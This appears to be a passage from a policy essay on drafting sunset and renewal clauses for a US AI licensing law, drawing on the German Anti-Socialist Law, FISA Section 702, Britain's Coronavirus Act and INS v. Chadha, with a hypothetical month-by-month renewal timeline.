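The same motives lead to different results under different rules. Fear of an election kept the Anti-Socialist Law in force in 1884 because Bismarck could call one. In the United States, fear has so far led to several bills and an executive order that Congress did not vote on, but no statute. The German vote most like an American renewal took place in January 1890, when a dispute over one clause defeated a law that most deputies wanted. The German law ended this way only after twelve years and a feud between the emperor and his chancellor, whereas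 in Congress a dispute over one clause, or over an unrelated bill, can be enough to block a renewal.

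## Which clauses turn an expiry date into a review

A drafter cannot change the motives of the legislators who will vote on a renewal, but can decide what they vote on, when they vote, what they know by then and what happens if the vote fails. Gersen's case for a second look depends on legislators learning something before they vote again. Berman expects them to renew bad laws anyway, and Kysar worries that they will weaken good laws or let them lapse. Few drafting choices satisfy all three writers, and several ease one problem by making another worse.

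### Choosing the date

Drafters often allow three to five years before a review, according to Molloy and colleagues, who add that the period should depend on when useful data will exist. Legislators would probably learn little about an AI licensing power from a shorter term. By a rough calculation, if the government decides 20 applications a year and wrongly refuses one in 20 on average, there is a 36% chance that the first year's decisions include no wrongful refusal, and a 13% chance that the first two years' decisions include none.

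The term should also start when the duties take effect. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that creating a new federal agency could take years, and that the agency would probably have to publish its licensing criteria for comment before issuing licences. If a three-year term began when the president signed the bill, half of it might pass before anyone applied for a licence.

Molloy and colleagues do not mention elections in their drafting advice, but elections have mattered at least as much as reviews. The Reichstag that first renewed the Anti-Socialist Law was the one that had passed it. If a law expires after the next election, some of the members voting on renewal will be new. If it expires just before an election, members will vote under the same fear of blame that carried the renewal of 1884. For the US Congress, early summer in an odd-numbered year is probably best,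 because new members have had time to read the evidence and will not face voters for more than a year. A three-year term that begins in an odd-numbered year ends in an election year, so the drafter should choose the expiry date and not just the number of years.

Two periods are poor choices for an expiry date. The first is the end of the US budget year on 30 September, the day the cybersecurity information-sharing act expired in 2025 as the government shut down. The second is the weeks between an election and the new Congress. In November 2026 more than 25 civil society groups opposed adding a renewal of Section 702, the foreign surveillance power, to the annual defence bill in those weeks, calling the idea "a serious procedural and substantive failure", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

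AI may change too fast for any fixed expiry date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) borrows from the rules for certifying aviation software and proposes that AI governance documents should lapse when certain events happen, as well as after a set time. Event triggers would make it harder to know when a document will expire. Molloy and colleagues already criticise a Canadian anti-terrorism law that set its expiry at the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after 31 December 2006, because few people could work out when that was. It would be safer to keep the expiry date fixed and let an event, such as a large jump in what models can do, trigger an early report.

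### Separate votes on separate powers

Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave members of parliament a vote every six months on a single motion stating that its temporary provisions "should not yet expire". Those provisions included powers to detain people who might be infectious and to ban public events. Ministers could end any one of them by regulation, but members could only keep or reject them all. Members debated the first motion for about an hour and a half.

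Separate votes would let members drop one power without ending the rest, which should appeal to Berman. But the German renewals show that each vote has to be final. In 1886 the Reichstag approved limits on one section after another, then rejected the amended bill and kept the old text. If each power had needed its own majority to survive, the deputies could not have restored the old text in one final vote.

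Holding a separate renewal vote on each provision breaks up bargains between legislators. Under the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, companies seeking to renew their protection from state laws would have faced demands to keep the audits too. With separate votes, they could have tried to renew the protection alone. Provisions that legislators traded for each other should therefore expire together and share one vote. Molloy and colleagues advise drafters to state precisely which parts of a law expire, but do not discuss whether each part should have its own vote.

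### Evidence before the vote

There is more guidance on evaluation than on any other choice. Molloy and colleagues want the law to say who reviews it, what they review, and when. The agency that applies a law has the best data but also a stake in a favourable review, so they suggest an independent reviewer for sensitive subjects. Their model is the British law that replaced control orders. Its reviewer reports every year, and the minister must lay the report before Parliament. They also praise a Tasmanian climate law that lists the questions its review must answer, because a review without set questions can avoid controversial ones.

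The report should arrive early enough for legislators to change the law. In Australia, most regulations expire after ten years, and the Attorney-General must give Parliament a list of them 18 months before they are due to expire. According to *Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025), from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, agencies also get reminders 12 and six months before expiry but often underestimate how long a rewrite takes.

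Evaluation costs money, and governments can ignore the findings, as the French government did after its surveillance trial. Kysar's side might still readily accept evaluation, because a good report can help defend a safeguard when nobody can see the accidents it prevented. An evaluator of AI rules would need a legal right to see companies' files.

Evaluators and legislators also need figures on how officials have used a power. During the pandemic, Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission complained that the government's two-monthly reports on the Coronavirus Act gave "minimal detail". American intelligence agencies have published more. The FBI's searches of Section 702 data for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The official report says the number "slightly increased", but because it gives both figures, readers can see that the rise was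 about a third. The totals do not show how many of the searches were justified.

A duty to publish also needs enforcement. In April 2026 senators wanted the secret court ruling on Section 702 released within 15 days, but it was still unpublished in early December. One possible penalty is that a power lapses if its figures are late, which works when the officials want the power. But officials who dislike the law, as an administration hostile to AI rules might, could end a safeguard by publishing nothing. It would be better to let the evaluator take the figures from the files and publish them itself. Some details would have to stay secret, because attackers could use a list of tests that dangerous models had passed.

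### What is left when the vote fails

Legislators fear a lapse less if a narrower rule takes over. Liu (2021) describes in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* how the PATRIOT Act let investigators ask for "any tangible thing" and lowered the standard they had to meet. When those amendments expired in 2020, the older, narrower law returned, and Congress has managed with it for more than six years.

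For an AI law, the fallback might be a duty to notify the government before releasing a model. Legislators who fear harsh laws could then vote against renewal with less risk of blame, and those who fear losing safeguards would still have that duty. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* supports the general idea by arguing that renewal depends on what would apply after a lapse. The main drawback is that the fallback is permanent, so legislators have to get that part right the first time. The fallback also reduces the pressure to renew a good law in full.

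A short automatic extension is meant for laws that most legislators want but have not got round to renewing. Australia's Attorney-General can postpone a regulation's expiry by up to two years, but must give reasons and sign the certificate before the expiry date, because it cannot revive a regulation that has already lapsed. Congress passes its own extensions case by case. Its second extension of Section 702 in April 2026, for 45 days, passed the Senate by voice vote and the House by 261 to 111 (The Washington Times, 2026).

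If an extension continues everything, legislators will soon treat the later deadline as the real one. An extension should keep existing arrangements running but stop officials from making new orders, so that supporters of the power still lose something on the original date.

The law also has to settle what happens to orders and cases that are open when it expires. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Sunsetting checklist* (2023) includes a check for such problems, and Molloy and colleagues want transitional rules wherever an expiry would leave gaps in people's rights. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the lapsed parts of the PATRIOT Act still applied to open investigations and to possible offences from before they expired.

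Rules that let orders issued under a law outlast it can defeat the law's expiry date. In 2008 Yahoo refused to obey a surveillance directive after the law behind it had briefly lapsed. According to the Brennan Center, the surveillance court ordered the company to comply, and Congress then strengthened the clause that kept such directives in force. The law firm Wiley adds that the government has in the past sought to renew directives shortly before the statute expired, so that they would continue past that date. The campaign group Demand Progress argues that the 2026 deadline applies to the statute but would not stop the surveillance program.

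An AI law could end every order no later than a few months after the expiry date, no matter when officials made it. Some duties should last longer. Even after the licensing system has gone, the government should have to protect the trade secrets that companies gave it, and fines for breaking the law while it was in force should still be payable.

### A limit on clean renewals

Neither Molloy and colleagues nor the Australian guidance proposes limiting how many times a legislature may renew a law without changing it. The closest precedent is the five-year limit Britain put on its terrorism law in 1984, after Lord Jellicoe's review.

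A limit on renewals would answer Berman's complaint that renewal becomes routine. But one legislature cannot bind the next, so a later majority could pass an act renewing the law a third or fourth time. Congress could put the limit in its own rules of procedure, which it often waives. A compulsory rewrite also invites changes in both directions, as it did in Britain, and companies would welcome a guaranteed chance to reopen a safety rule. The limit is probably the least useful of these choices, and separate final votes would achieve much of the same purpose.

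### The veto of May 1878 and *INS v. Chadha*

All these clauses concern the vote on the law as a whole. The bill that the Reichstag rejected in May 1878 would also have let deputies overrule individual decisions. Under the text Pack reprints, the Bundesrat, rather than the police, would have banned publications and societies that pursued the aims of Social Democracy. It would have had to report each ban to the Reichstag at once, or when the Reichstag next met, and lift the ban if the Reichstag demanded it. The Reichstag could not have overruled police decisions to forbid or break up meetings.

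This check might have suited the Reichstag of the 1880s better than renewal votes did. The Free-minded Party, which refused on principle to vote for even a milder special law, could have voted to lift a ban without approving anything. A simple majority would have been enough, without the Bundesrat's agreement. But by Bebel's count the authorities banned nearly 1,700 publications and associations in twelve years, or about 140 a year, so the deputies would have examined only a few of them.

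The US Congress once had many vetoes of this kind. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and in 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation after finding that it would cause him extreme hardship. The law allowed either house of Congress to cancel such a suspension. In December 1975, after a committee had reviewed 340 cases, the House of Representatives cancelled his suspension and five others. The members had no printed text, held no debate and took no recorded vote.

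In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto. It reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, which is lawmaking. Under the Constitution, Congress can make law only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president, who may veto it. A resolution of both houses that never reaches the president fails the same test. So would a clause that let Congress, acting alone, cancel an order against an AI company, even though the company would benefit.

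The court removed only the veto and left the executive's power in place. Justice Lewis Powell, in a concurring opinion in the Reagan Library's files, noted that Congress had written such vetoes into hundreds of statutes since the 1930s. Congress had given away powers on the understanding that it could overrule their use, and now it could overrule them only by passing a new law. A drafter who relies on an unusual check should add a clause that ends the power if a court strikes the check down.

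The opinion allows expiry dates, since the court listed time limits and reporting duties among the controls Congress may lawfully use. It also quoted James Madison's prediction in 1787 that in doubtful cases legislators would limit the duration of laws so "as to require renewal instead of repeal".

An AI law could apply this to single orders. Under the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, the Commerce Secretary could have renewed an order against a model every 90 days without limit. A stricter version would end the order after a year unless Congress passed a law to keep it. The order would lapse on its own, so Congress would not need a veto. But a Congress that struggles to renew popular laws could easily let a justified order lapse, so the one-year limit is best kept for long orders against named companies.

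### A three-year licensing power, month by month

Suppose Congress passes a licensing law in 2027. From 1 July 2028, developers need a licence from the Commerce Department before they release a frontier model. The department can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it, or order a released model off the market. Each of these powers ends on 30 June 2031 unless Congress renews it in a separate vote. A permanent part of the law requires developers to notify the department 30 days before a release and to report serious incidents. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, evaluates the law and has direct access to the licensing files.

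| Month | Date | What is due | Who must act | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 January 2030 | Figures on all licences, refusals, conditions and withdrawals, and a list of the powers that will expire | Commerce Secretary | The evaluator publishes the figures itself |
| 24 | 1 July 2030 | A separate finding on each power | The evaluator | Congress has the figures but no independent judgment |
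| 30 | 1 January 2031 | A reply to the findings, and a request that names the powers to keep | Commerce Secretary | The new Congress works from the evaluation alone |
| 36 | 30 June 2031 | A vote on each power | Both houses and the president | The powers to refuse, attach new conditions and withdraw end; existing conditions last until 31 October; notification and incident reports continue |

A new Congress meets in early January 2031, so its members have almost six months to vote before the deadline, and the next election is 16 months after it. The extension for existing conditions runs until 31 October so that it covers the summer recess and the budget deadline. A shutdown as long as the one in 2025, which lasted until 12 November, would still continue past that date.

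The weakest point is the evaluation due at month 24. Nobody can force an evaluator to finish on time or write a clear report, and if applications came in at 20 a year, the evaluator would have seen fewer than 40 decisions by then.

### After an incident

Suppose a licensed model breaks into a hospital network in April 2031. Congressional leaders respond by putting all three powers, a wider definition of a frontier model and a new five-year term into a spending bill that members are afraid to reject. Nothing in the 2027 law, including its requirement for separate votes, can prevent this, because a later act overrides an earlier one.

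The evaluation would still matter because the evaluator published it nine months before the incident, so nobody could have written it to suit that week's mood. If the evaluator found that the department had misused the withdrawal power, opponents could quote the finding. They could also answer the claim that all protection would vanish on 30 June, since the conditions on existing models would last until October and developers would still have to report incidents. These arguments might win a shorter renewal, but I doubt they would often win a narrower one, given how rarely legislators narrowed security powers soon after an attack. The incident is also evidence for licensing, so quickly renewing the power to refuse might be right.

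### In a deadlock

Suppose there is no incident, and the House wants to keep all three powers while the Senate wants to drop the power to withdraw released models. Under a single vote, each house could pass a renewal and the whole system could still lapse, as section 215 of the PATRIOT Act did in 2020. With a separate vote on each power, they can renew the powers to refuse and to attach conditions, and only the disputed power ends.

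If they agree on nothing, all three powers end on 30 June. Opponents of licensing gain by waiting, but notification and incident reports continue. The president might restrict models under export control law instead, as the government did in June 2026. To prevent that, the permanent part of the law would need a clause like the FRONTIER Act's, which made its own orders the only way to restrict a model over catastrophic risk.

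If German deputies had voted separately on the expulsion power in January 1890, they would probably have ended it and made the rest of the Anti-Socialist Law permanent.
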